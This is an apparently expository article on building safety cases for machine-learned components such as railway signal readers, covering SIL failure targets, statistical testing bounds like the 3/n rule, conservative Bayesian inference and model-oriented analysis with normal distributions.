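# Model-oriented and black-box safety cases for machine-learned components, and the case for restricting model types

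## Safety cases, failure targets and learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers would like to use such components for decisions that lives depend on. One possible use is reading railway signals. A human driver stops if the signal is red. On a driverless train, a learned component has to report whether the signal in a camera image is red or green.

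The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the component mistakes green for red, the train brakes unnecessarily and the passengers arrive late. If it mistakes red for green, the train continues onto track where another train may be standing. Safety engineers call the misread red a dangerous failure and the misread green a safe one. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* includes this division among the basic ways of sorting failures. An overall accuracy score does not distinguish between the two, so a component that is right 99.9% of the time might make all its mistakes on red signals.

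EPSF, the French rail safety authority, works through a similar case in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). A camera component checks the track and reports either no obstacle, a solid obstacle (a human, animal, tree or rock) or smoke. The train continues if the component reports no obstacle and brakes if it reports a solid one. For smoke, the train accelerates to the permitted maximum speed, because a fire beside the line could spread to a stopped train. Confusing a rock with a tree doesn't affect safety, because the train brakes for both. Safety depends on how far the outputs "no obstacle" and "smoke" can be trusted. For the signal reader, the corresponding number is the share of red signals that it misreads as green.

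### The safety case and who assesses it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The use and environment matter because an argument that a component reads signals well in a metro tunnel gives little support for using it on a main line in snow.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets the European Union's rules for building and checking such an argument on the railways. The company that wants to change the railway, typically an operator, infrastructure manager or manufacturer, must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. It enters them in a hazard record and shows how it controls each one. An assessment body, which may belong to the same company if it is independent enough, then examines the process and its results and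 writes a report. The company may disagree with the report but must justify the disagreement in writing. Finally, it declares that it controls every identified hazard to an acceptable level.

EPSF explains that French authorisation covers a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, so a learned component cannot be approved by itself. The train's safety case must cover the component, and for that the assessor needs a maximum probability for each wrong output that could create a hazard.

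### How a function gets its target

How small that probability must be depends on what the failure would cause. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries, expresses the limit as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that set how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) contains several methods for choosing the grade, some numerical and some qualitative. That edition is still the published one, though voting on a replacement for the standard's first part, IEC (2026), closed on 13 November 2026.

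Suppose an accident would happen once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once in 5,000 years. The safety function then has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That limit is a probability of failure on demand of 0.002, which falls within SIL 2.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
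|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group of the standard's users, gives the per-demand bands. These bands are for functions that are needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off valve. The hourly bands are for functions that work continuously or very often. The *IEC 62061* page from Pilz, an automation company, lists the same hourly figures for SIL 1 to SIL 3 in machinery.

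The European Commission adds two hourly failure targets for electronic systems on European railways. The first applies where a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several. No further risk reduction is required once the company has demonstrated a failure frequency of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. Where the likely result is a critical accident, which affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. In the table, 10⁻⁹ is the lower limit of SIL 4, and 10⁻⁷ is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

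When a train meets many signals an hour, these hourly figures imply stricter ones per signal. If it met ten red signals an hour, and every misreading led directly to a catastrophe, 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow one misreading in ten billion red signals. "Directly" means that no further failure has to occur. If a separate system would stop the train anyway, the company may argue for a less demanding target.

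Jens Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Hendrik Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, write in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box, so a learned component can receive a SIL by the same methods as a conventional one. A driverless vehicle would need a SIL, though a system that a human can always override normally would not. The difficulty is in showing that a learned component meets its SIL.

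### Random hardware failures and systematic software faults

Engineers have two different ways of showing this for conventional equipment. Hardware wears out, and the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety describes the resulting failures as occurring randomly in time. Systematic faults are errors in the specification or design that cause a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic.

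Only random failures go into the numerical calculation. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from the functional safety firm exida, the standards committees left out systematic failures because they thought a change to the design or procedure could fix such a fault permanently.

A worked example from the 61508 Association illustrates the division. A protection system has three pressure transmitters, of which two must agree, a logic unit, and two shut-off valves, either of which is enough on its own. The calculation includes failure rates for each part, a yearly test, and an allowance for causes that disable several parts at once, but no term for mistakes in the program. It gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.00129, mostly from the valves. If the yearly test finds only 85% of hidden faults in the valves, 90% in the transmitters and 98% in the logic unit,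 the probability rises to 0.00339. Both results fall within SIL 2.

For such mistakes, the European Commission asks for safety and quality processes, such as careful specification, reviews and testing, that follow recognised standards and are as strict as the target requires. Hardware engineers therefore have to produce a number, while programmers have to show good practice. A learned component does not fit either approach well because of how it is trained.

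### What training produces

Training starts from examples with known answers, such as pictures of signals that someone has labelled red or green. The training program runs the component on a picture, compares the output with the label and, if they differ, adjusts the component's internal numbers, called parameters. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. A component that sorts inputs into categories is a classifier. The model class is the set of functions that training can produce. Four model classes come up repeatedly in the debate about safety.

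A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With two measurements, say redness and brightness, its boundary between "red" and "green" is a straight line. A support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples on either side, and a function called a kernel allows that boundary to curve. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether redness exceeds 0.6, until it reaches an answer.

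A neural network passes the measurements through layers of simple units. For a small network with one intermediate layer, Braband and Schäbe write the function as

F(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is the list of inputs and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each of the N units computes a weighted sum of the inputs using weights w, adds an offset b and applies φ to the result. The network then sums the units' outputs, weighted by v. Training sets the values of v, w and b. Larger networks stack many such layers.

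EPSF observes that a program built from hand-written rules gives the expected result if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. A trained component can give a wrong answer even when every line of code is right, because the answer depends on parameter values that no person chose. The authority uses the example of a component that separates "path clear" signals from all others, and traces its errors to three causes. The model class may contain no function that follows the true boundary. The training pictures may leave out situations that occur on the line. Training may also stop at parameter values that are not the best the class allows, a known risk with deep neural networks. The first cause matters for any proposal to restrict model classes, because a narrower class can represent fewer boundaries.

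The debate mostly concerns frozen models, whose parameters no longer change after approval. EPSF argues that investigators need frozen models so that, after an accident, they can restore the component to its state at the time and replay the event. A component that kept learning in service would also gradually diverge from the one the assessor examined.

### A share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe respond to the misfit by assigning the learned component a failure probability, as if it were hardware. A SIL limits the total of random dangerous failures, and that total can be divided between components. At SIL 1 the probability of failure on demand must stay below 0.1, and Braband and Schäbe suggest that 0.05 might go to the hardware and 0.05 to the learned algorithm. At SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, so an even split would allow the algorithm 0.00005, or one misread red signal in 20,000.

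The safety case then has two parts, as Braband and Schäbe (2022) explain in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*. The first covers the hardware and the code that runs the trained function, and perhaps the training tools. They expect the software requirements to be easy to meet, since the code only has to evaluate a fairly simple formula. They see the difficulty in the second part, which has to show that the trained function itself stays within its share of the tolerable failure rate.

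"Random" may be the wrong word for a frozen classifier's errors, since it normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs, and a network's misreading of a certain view of a certain signal fits that definition rather well. Braband and Schäbe concede in 2022 that one could interpret such errors as systematic. They ask whether anyone may put into service a system that is known to react wrongly to certain data, or whether those data and everything close to them have to be excluded from its use. They conclude that one will possibly have to tolerate some errors, and with them a certain hazard rate.

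The budget makes most sense if the randomness comes from the railway rather than the component. The pictures the component will receive tomorrow are uncertain, and the failure probability is the probability that it receives one it gets wrong. This probability depends on both the component and the line, so it can change when the infrastructure manager installs a new type of signal, even if the component stays the same. For the same reason, duplication helps much less than it does with hardware. A second relay may well work when the first has worn out, but a second copy of the same classifier repeats the mistake if it receives the same picture.

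### Two routes, and the proposal to restrict model types

There are two ways to argue that the component stays within its share. The black-box route uses only observed inputs and outputs to derive a statistical bound on the failure rate. Developers train the component, freeze it, and run it on a very large sample of cases with known answers. They can also run it in regular service without giving it control of anything. Braband and Schäbe think this is feasible, especially where equipment can collect the data automatically. But they expect tests and operating experience to suffice only for low safety integrity levels such as SIL 1, because a lower target failure rate requires more tests.

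For higher grades they turn to the model-oriented route, in which the developer argues for safety by analysing the learned function, the process that generates its data, or both, as mathematical models. The developer has to disclose the model to the assessor, who checks it much like a formula for a train's braking curve. Such a case could, in their view, rest on existing safety standards, which is attractive to industry because it would not have to wait for new ones.

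Braband and Schäbe state the thesis of their 2020 paper as "The more flexible the model, the more complicated the analysis has to be." They conclude that it seems useful to restrict the types of model in critical systems, which would simplify both design and assessment, but they do not list permitted types. Two years later, they call neural networks a difficult case, with sometimes amazing results that are hard to explain. They suggest that support vector machines could have an advantage because their structure is easier to explain and they have provable properties.

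In this argument, "model" can mean either the learned function, which turns a picture into "red" or "green", or the data model, an explicit assumption about how the pictures and their true labels arise in service. The 2020 paper's worked example concerns the data model. In it, the classifier is assumed to see a single measurement that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The paper's recommendation to restrict model types, however, concerns the function. Braband and Schäbe separate the two more clearly in 2022, when they say that proof will be easier for data with a known structure, such as readings from a physical sensor, and for methods whose structure people understand. They adopt the computer scientist Judea Pearl's demand that one "formulate a model of the process that generates the data".

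Each kind of knowledge can exist without the other. Consider a component that measures how red the lamp looks and reports red above some threshold. Anyone can read this function in full, but how often it will miss a red signal depends on faded lenses, low sun and dirt on the camera, so someone has to count errors in tests or assume a distribution for the measurements. Now consider a network with a million parameters that nobody can interpret. If engineers had a data model they had good reason to trust, they could generate pictures from it, run the network on them and estimate its failure rate without understanding the network. The data model has to be suitable, as Braband and Schäbe acknowledge when they discuss simulated test data.

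Restricting the model class therefore makes only the function easier to analyse. If an operator replaced the network with a linear classifier, an assessor could check its rule line by line, but the operator would still need to know what red signals look like to the camera in fog.

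## Treating the component as a black box: failure rates from testing

In the black-box approach, developers freeze the trained component and collect new cases in the same proportions as they occur in service. Someone establishes the right answer for each case. The developers then run the component on all the cases, count the dangerous errors and compute an upper bound on the failure probability. The assessor compares that bound with the component's share of the failure budget.

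For the signal reader, only red signals count as cases. If 5,000 of 100,000 test pictures show red signals, the test has 5,000 cases.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the component misreads each red signal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it reads n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so engineers who have seen one can rule out large values of p. By convention they rule out every value that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The bound is the value of p for which

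(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Braband and Schäbe use this rule for a component that makes yes-or-no decisions. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻³ takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and supporting 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000. An algorithm allotted half the SIL 4 budget, a failure probability of 0.00005, needs 60,000.

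If the component makes one error, the bound becomes the value of p at which zero errors and one error together have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

If we write m for np, this is close to e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 4.74. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so one error in 3,000 tests raises it from 0.0010 to 0.0016. With two errors, the bound is about 6.3/n.

A component has to be much better than its target to pass such a test reliably. One with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, gets through 3,000 tests without an error only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, therefore plans the test around both possible mistakes, accepting a bad component and rejecting a good one. With p₀ as the permitted failure probability and p as the one the developer expects, his formula for the number of cases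 is

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the allowed probability of each mistake, and both are 1.645 when that probability is 5%. For p₀ = 0.001 and p = 0.0005, the formula gives about 31,500 cases, ten times as many as the 3/n rule. The component can make some errors and still pass the larger test.

### Failure-free hours and the size of a fleet

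The same reasoning works for time in service. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the 95% upper bound on λ after T failure-free hours is 3/T. Engineers call an argument from such a record "proven in use".

Braband and Schäbe require 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say that this many are hard to accumulate. Three million hours support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, while 300 million support 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates 5 million hours a year, which gives the following times.

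| Target rate per hour | Place in the SIL bands | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet | Time if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | lenient end of SIL 1 | 300,000 | 22 days | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1/SIL 2 boundary | 3 million | 7 months | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2/SIL 3 boundary | 30 million | 6 years | 9.5 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3/SIL 4 boundary | 300 million | 60 years | 95 years |
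| 10⁻⁹ | strict end of SIL 4 | 3 billion | 600 years | 950 years |

The right target depends on how often the component is used. If it reads 30,000 red signals in testing without an error, the bound is 10⁻⁴ per signal, which would look like SIL 4 in the bands for occasional use. But a train that meets ten red signals an hour and misreads one in 10,000 has a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours on average, a hundred times too often even for SIL 1.

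The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet can establish its rate of minor crashes much sooner because they are far more frequent, but that rate supports a claim about deaths only if whatever prevents minor crashes also prevents fatal ones.

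### The infeasibility arguments

Researchers worked through these numbers for conventional software long before anyone proposed learned components for such roles. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, one test system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

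Some engineers hoped to save time with reliability growth models, in which they fix each fault as testing reveals it, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a system that takes ten inputs a second, the target corresponds to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The extrapolated line reaches this target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

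Butler and Finelli show that testing takes far less time if a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test each input quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, 1.14 million years of testing becomes 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control takes at least ten inputs a second, but a signal reader that judges one picture at a time comes closer to it. At ten red signals an hour, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 30 billion readings without an error. A thousand computers, each reading ten pictures a second, would finish in five weeks. But it would be hard to find 30 billion independent, correctly labelled pictures of red signals, since the fleet of 1,000 trains would need 600 years to encounter that many.

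Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical target. The targets often lie near or beyond what the state of the art can achieve. A failure-free record gives little assurance about the future. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after T failure-free hours the probability of another t hours without a failure is T/(T + t). One failure-free year for the whole fleet therefore gives even odds of a second, and 99% confidence in the next year would require 99 failure-free years.

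According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at SIL 4, but says elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing before use cannot give a low enough bound on the failure rate for systems such as avionics, and asks whether the software needs to be that reliable. Railway software may not need to be, if something else would stop the train after a misread signal.

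### Adding earlier evidence

The calculations above treat the test as the only evidence. In practice the assessor usually knows something beforehand, perhaps from an earlier version of the component or from the way the developers built it. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure probabilities, and update it with the test results. But few people could defend a complete prior, and its shape at very small failure probabilities can determine the conclusion.

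Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001 and claims nothing else. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the worst result.

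Write θ for the prior confidence (0.9), ε for the value it refers to (0.001) and b for the bound the safety case needs, where b is larger than ε. The worst prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, the least favourable value it allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an unacceptable component is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean tests, the confidence that p is at most b is therefore at least

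θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If b is 0.01, 83 clean tests raise this to 95%, compared with 299 without the prior evidence. An assessor who began with only 50% confidence would need 326 tests, slightly more than with no prior, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other 50%.

The saving is a constant factor and does not change how the testing effort grows as the target failure rate falls. With a required bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour and 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the fleet of 1,000 trains would need about 830 million failure-free hours, or 166 years instead of 600. To cut this to a few years, the assessor would have to be almost 95% confident before the test began, and the safety case would then rest on the prior evidence. Such evidence is hard to obtain for a learned component, because careful programming does little to show that the trained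 parameters are right.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to driverless cars, using the RAND study for comparison. Its version also works with records that contain failures, which matters because learned components fail in operation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. Each extra belief makes the result less pessimistic, but the assessor has to justify that belief.

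### Tests that are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during a 20-second approach produces 200 pictures of one signal in one kind of light. If a dirty lens causes one misreading, it will probably cause many. Suppose 150 approaches produce 30,000 pictures without a misreading. If pictures from the same approach tend to succeed or fail together, the developers have run closer to 150 independent tests than 30,000, and the bound is about 0.02 instead of 0.0001.

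An aviation example shows how much can depend on this assumption. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network examines 12 successive pictures, and the component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability q, independently, the chance of seven or more misses is

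the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) qᵏ(1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 12. This meets the objective as long as q is at most 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires at most 0.1, at which the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses one picture in ten would do, and a demanding target for the system has become a modest one for the network.

He sizes the test set using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured average differs from the true one by more than a tolerance t, whatever the distribution. The inequality keeps that chance to at most δ if there are at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²) independent samples, which is 26,393 pictures for t = 0.012 and δ = 0.001.

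Pai acknowledges that successive pictures of one sign are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it, so developers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. If a faded sign made the network miss the sign in all 12 pictures, and this happened on one approach in ten, the network would still meet the per-picture requirement while the component missed 500 times as many signs as the objective allows. Developers could avoid this problem by testing whole approaches. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would directly support a missed-sign rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

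When test runs are dependent, further failure-free runs can even lower confidence in a component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to runs that may influence one another. An assessor who allows for strong dependence can explain a long failure-free record in two ways. The component may be reliable enough, or it may be slightly too unreliable and produce its successes in long streaks. Under some prior beliefs, the second explanation becomes more likely relative to the first as the record grows, so the conservative confidence eventually falls.

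### Unrepresentative samples

A bound applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both counted correctly, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there needs the accuracy for that mixture, which is 90.7%.

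Wiesbrock's remedy is to catalogue the operating environment's track types, signals, weather and other features, with a probability for each combination. Engineers specify how often each feature occurs and how features depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. They can then draw test cases from the catalogue or re-weight old results to match it. Re-weighting changes the statistical confidence, and it cannot supply results for untested combinations. Wiesbrock demonstrates the catalogue for automatic train operation. The component remains a black box, but the safety case now depends on a partial data model, and someone has to justify its probabilities.

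Even a perfectly representative average can conceal a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating performance separately for each situation, such as rain at night, and then combining the estimates according to how often the situations occur. They have in mind components that run in "shadow mode", where the component processes live data but its outputs control nothing. Within each situation they assume a constant failure probability, and their estimate of the success rate is

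(successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

The method was tested on YOLOv12, a neural network that finds objects in pictures, using 10,000 road images from the BDD100K collection. Across all conditions, the network found 16,101 people and missed 8,549.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
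| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

Twenty-two people in fog is a small sample, and some of them may have been in the same picture. But if the 22 were independent, a network that finds 65% of people in fog would find five or fewer in less than one in 10,000 such samples. The pooled figure of 0.653 does not show this problem. Herd and colleagues also report that the combined estimate has about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, because it accounts for the situations with little data.

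This detail requires more testing. To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ separately in each of eight situations, a railway would need 240,000 red signals without a failure instead of 30,000. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce about a million situations, most of which would have no data. The road images contained only one example of a truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The formula gives 0.33 for that situation, mostly because of the added constants. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth in situations and that their combined estimate leaves out any condition nobody thought to define.

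### Wrong labels, new surroundings and retrained components

Labeling errors limit how low a failure rate a test can demonstrate. If the people who label the pictures and the component both mistake a faint red lamp in low sun for green, the test records a correct answer. If this happens once in 10,000 red signals, a test of 300,000 with no recorded failures contains about 30 uncounted misreadings, and the bound of 10⁻⁵ is too low by a factor of ten. Service records have a similar weakness, because a misread red signal on a train in shadow mode goes unrecorded unless something compares the component's output with the signal's true state.

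The environment can also change after approval. A component might misread one red signal in 100,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog. If fog accounts for 0.1% of red signals, the overall failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the operator moves the trains to a line where fog accounts for 1%, it rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as high, although none of the component's parameters have changed. Braband and Schäbe therefore list an unchanging operating environment among their minimum requirements. A bound from ordinary service also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

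Retraining a network restarts the count of test hours, because the earlier hours tested a different component. When programmers correct one line of conventional code, they can often argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining can shift every parameter, so a network that has learned to read one troublesome signal may misread others that it used to get right. The earlier test hours may still serve as prior evidence if the developer can show how the versions are related.

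Reusing a test set to choose between models can also invalidate a claimed failure rate. Suppose 20 independently trained versions all have a failure probability of 3/n, so that each has a 5% chance of passing n tests without an error. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer submits a version that passed and doesn't mention the others, the stated 95% confidence is unjustified. The final test therefore needs new cases that the people choosing the model can't access.

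### Enlarging the sample

Real cases are expensive, so developers look for ways to generate more. Braband and Schäbe discuss three. The simplest is the bootstrap, which draws new random samples from the data already collected. They note that this reuse yields little new knowledge. For a failure bound, it can yield none. If 3,000 pictures contain no error, no sample drawn from them will contain one. A developer could draw three million pictures from that set and compute a bound of 10⁻⁶, but the evidence would still support only 10⁻³.

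A developer might also cut the data into parts and recombine them, for example by pasting 100 photographed lamps onto 300 backgrounds to get 30,000 pictures. This is useful if errors come from the combination, such as a red lamp in front of a red-brick wall. If they come from the lamp itself, such as a faded lens, the sample still contains only 100 independent cases. Recombination also changes how often particular lamps and backgrounds appear together, so the new pictures may need re-weighting.

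Simulation can produce conditions that rarely occur. If fog accounts for one red signal in 1,000, a railway would have to collect about 3 million red signals at random to obtain 3,000 in fog, while a simulator can generate those 3,000 directly. The failure rate in fog can then be weighted by how often fog occurs. But Braband and Schäbe warn that a developer must add new cases, not just inflate the original sample. The simulation model also has to be suitable, and checking that runs into the original difficulty, because engineers need real data about one-in-a-million failures to confirm that a simulator produces them at the right frequency.

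*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which regulators set a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, and developers use a statistical tool called RoMA to prove compliance. RoMA generates many disturbed copies of a real input and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer on each copy. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a wrong answer's score is to cross a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average.

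The fitted curve lets the developer estimate failures too rare to appear among the copies, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve's far tail, where there are no data to check it. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities on networks of 300 neurons. For typing errors in text, where the scores failed the normality check, one estimate was 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for a robustness score, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹, the hourly target Levy and Perl adopt for their example of an emergency braking system.

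They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ in advance, but they do not give the result. The inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate an average to within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, because the number grows with the square of the precision. The 3/n approach, adjusted to 99% confidence, would need 4.6 billion tests without a failure. The braking example reports no measured failure rate. gRoMA also disturbs only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in the undisturbed picture. The certificate could at most cover the effect of the chosen disturbances, and the developer would need a separate test for ordinary errors.

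### Where testing is enough

The black-box approach is practical when the target is modest and cases are plentiful. At the lenient end of SIL 1, the fleet of 1,000 trains could in principle collect the required failure-free hours in about three weeks. Testing should last longer than that, because three weeks in July, for example, would include no snow. A full year would cover the seasons, and its 5 million hours, if failure-free, would support a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the SIL 2 band. The claim would be weaker if the observations were dependent or if the component were given only part of the failure budget.

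Signal reading also suits the automatic data collection that Braband and Schäbe have in mind. The signalling system controls which lamp is lit, so a railway could match its records with each train's position and label the pictures without human help. Trains could run the component in shadow mode while drivers or existing equipment remained in charge. A small operator with only 20 trains, however, would need three years to reach 300,000 hours, and any retraining during that period would restart the count.

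Showing that the collected sample is representative would still take a lot of work. Braband and Schäbe remark that developers may have to analyse the data in so much detail that deriving a good statistical model would be easier than training a component and demonstrably testing it.

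## Treating the component as a statistical model: failure probabilities from assumptions

If developers have to study their data that closely anyway, they can write what they learn into a data model and calculate the failure probability from it. Because the model gives probabilities for events that nobody has observed yet, they need far fewer tests. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe did this calculation for about the simplest classifier possible. They treat machine learning as statistical fitting. Training a neural network resembles drawing a line through points on a graph, but with many more parameters and dimensions. On this view, a trained component can fail in all the ways a fitted line can.

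### What Anscombe's data sets imply for training

They illustrate this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each set has eleven points. In all four, x averages 9, y averages 7.50, the correlation is 0.816, and the least-squares line is y = 3 + 0.5x. But the sets look very different on a graph.

In one set the points lie on a smooth arch, so a straight line is the wrong model. Within the range of the data, the line is never off by more than about two units. But at x = 20 it predicts 13, while the arch, if it continued, would have fallen to about −1. More points from the same range would not improve the prediction. Braband and Schäbe conclude that a correct model is necessary no matter how long the training or how good the data.

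Another set has ten points on an almost perfect line with a slope of about 0.35, and one point far above it. That outlier pulls the fitted slope up to 0.5. Developers therefore need a way to detect outliers and a rule for when to remove them. For the signal reader, whether to remove an outlier is a safety decision, because an odd reading from a red lamp might be a camera fault or the only record of a rare kind of light.

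In the set with the worst sampling, ten points share the value x = 8 and a single point at x = 19 determines the whole slope. This is why the data must be representative. A component trained on thousands of daytime pictures and one nighttime picture would have a similar problem.

The line does suit the remaining set, whose points scatter loosely around it. But whether a line suits the data depends on how one measures the fit. Least squares gives equal weight to equal deviations above and below the line, whereas the signal reader's two mistakes are far from equal. So developers also have to justify their measure of fit.

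No real measurement follows a bell curve exactly, so it is too strict to demand an exactly correct model. A safety case can use an approximate model as long as the model does not understate the probability of a dangerous error. That probability depends on the extreme values of the measurement, where there is little or no data.

### One measurement and two bell curves

Braband and Schäbe's example has two classes, "left" and "right", and one measurement that follows a normal distribution in each class. They call it academic because they assume they know the true model. For the signal reader, let "left" be red, "right" be green, and the measurement X be how green the lamp looks on a scale from 0 to 100. The component reports red if X is at most some threshold z, and green otherwise.

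If the developers know the mean and standard deviation of X for both colours, the two error probabilities are

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_red)/σ_red) for a red signal read as green, and

β = Φ((z − m_green)/σ_green) for a green signal read as red.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Raising the threshold makes the dangerous error rarer and the harmless one more common.

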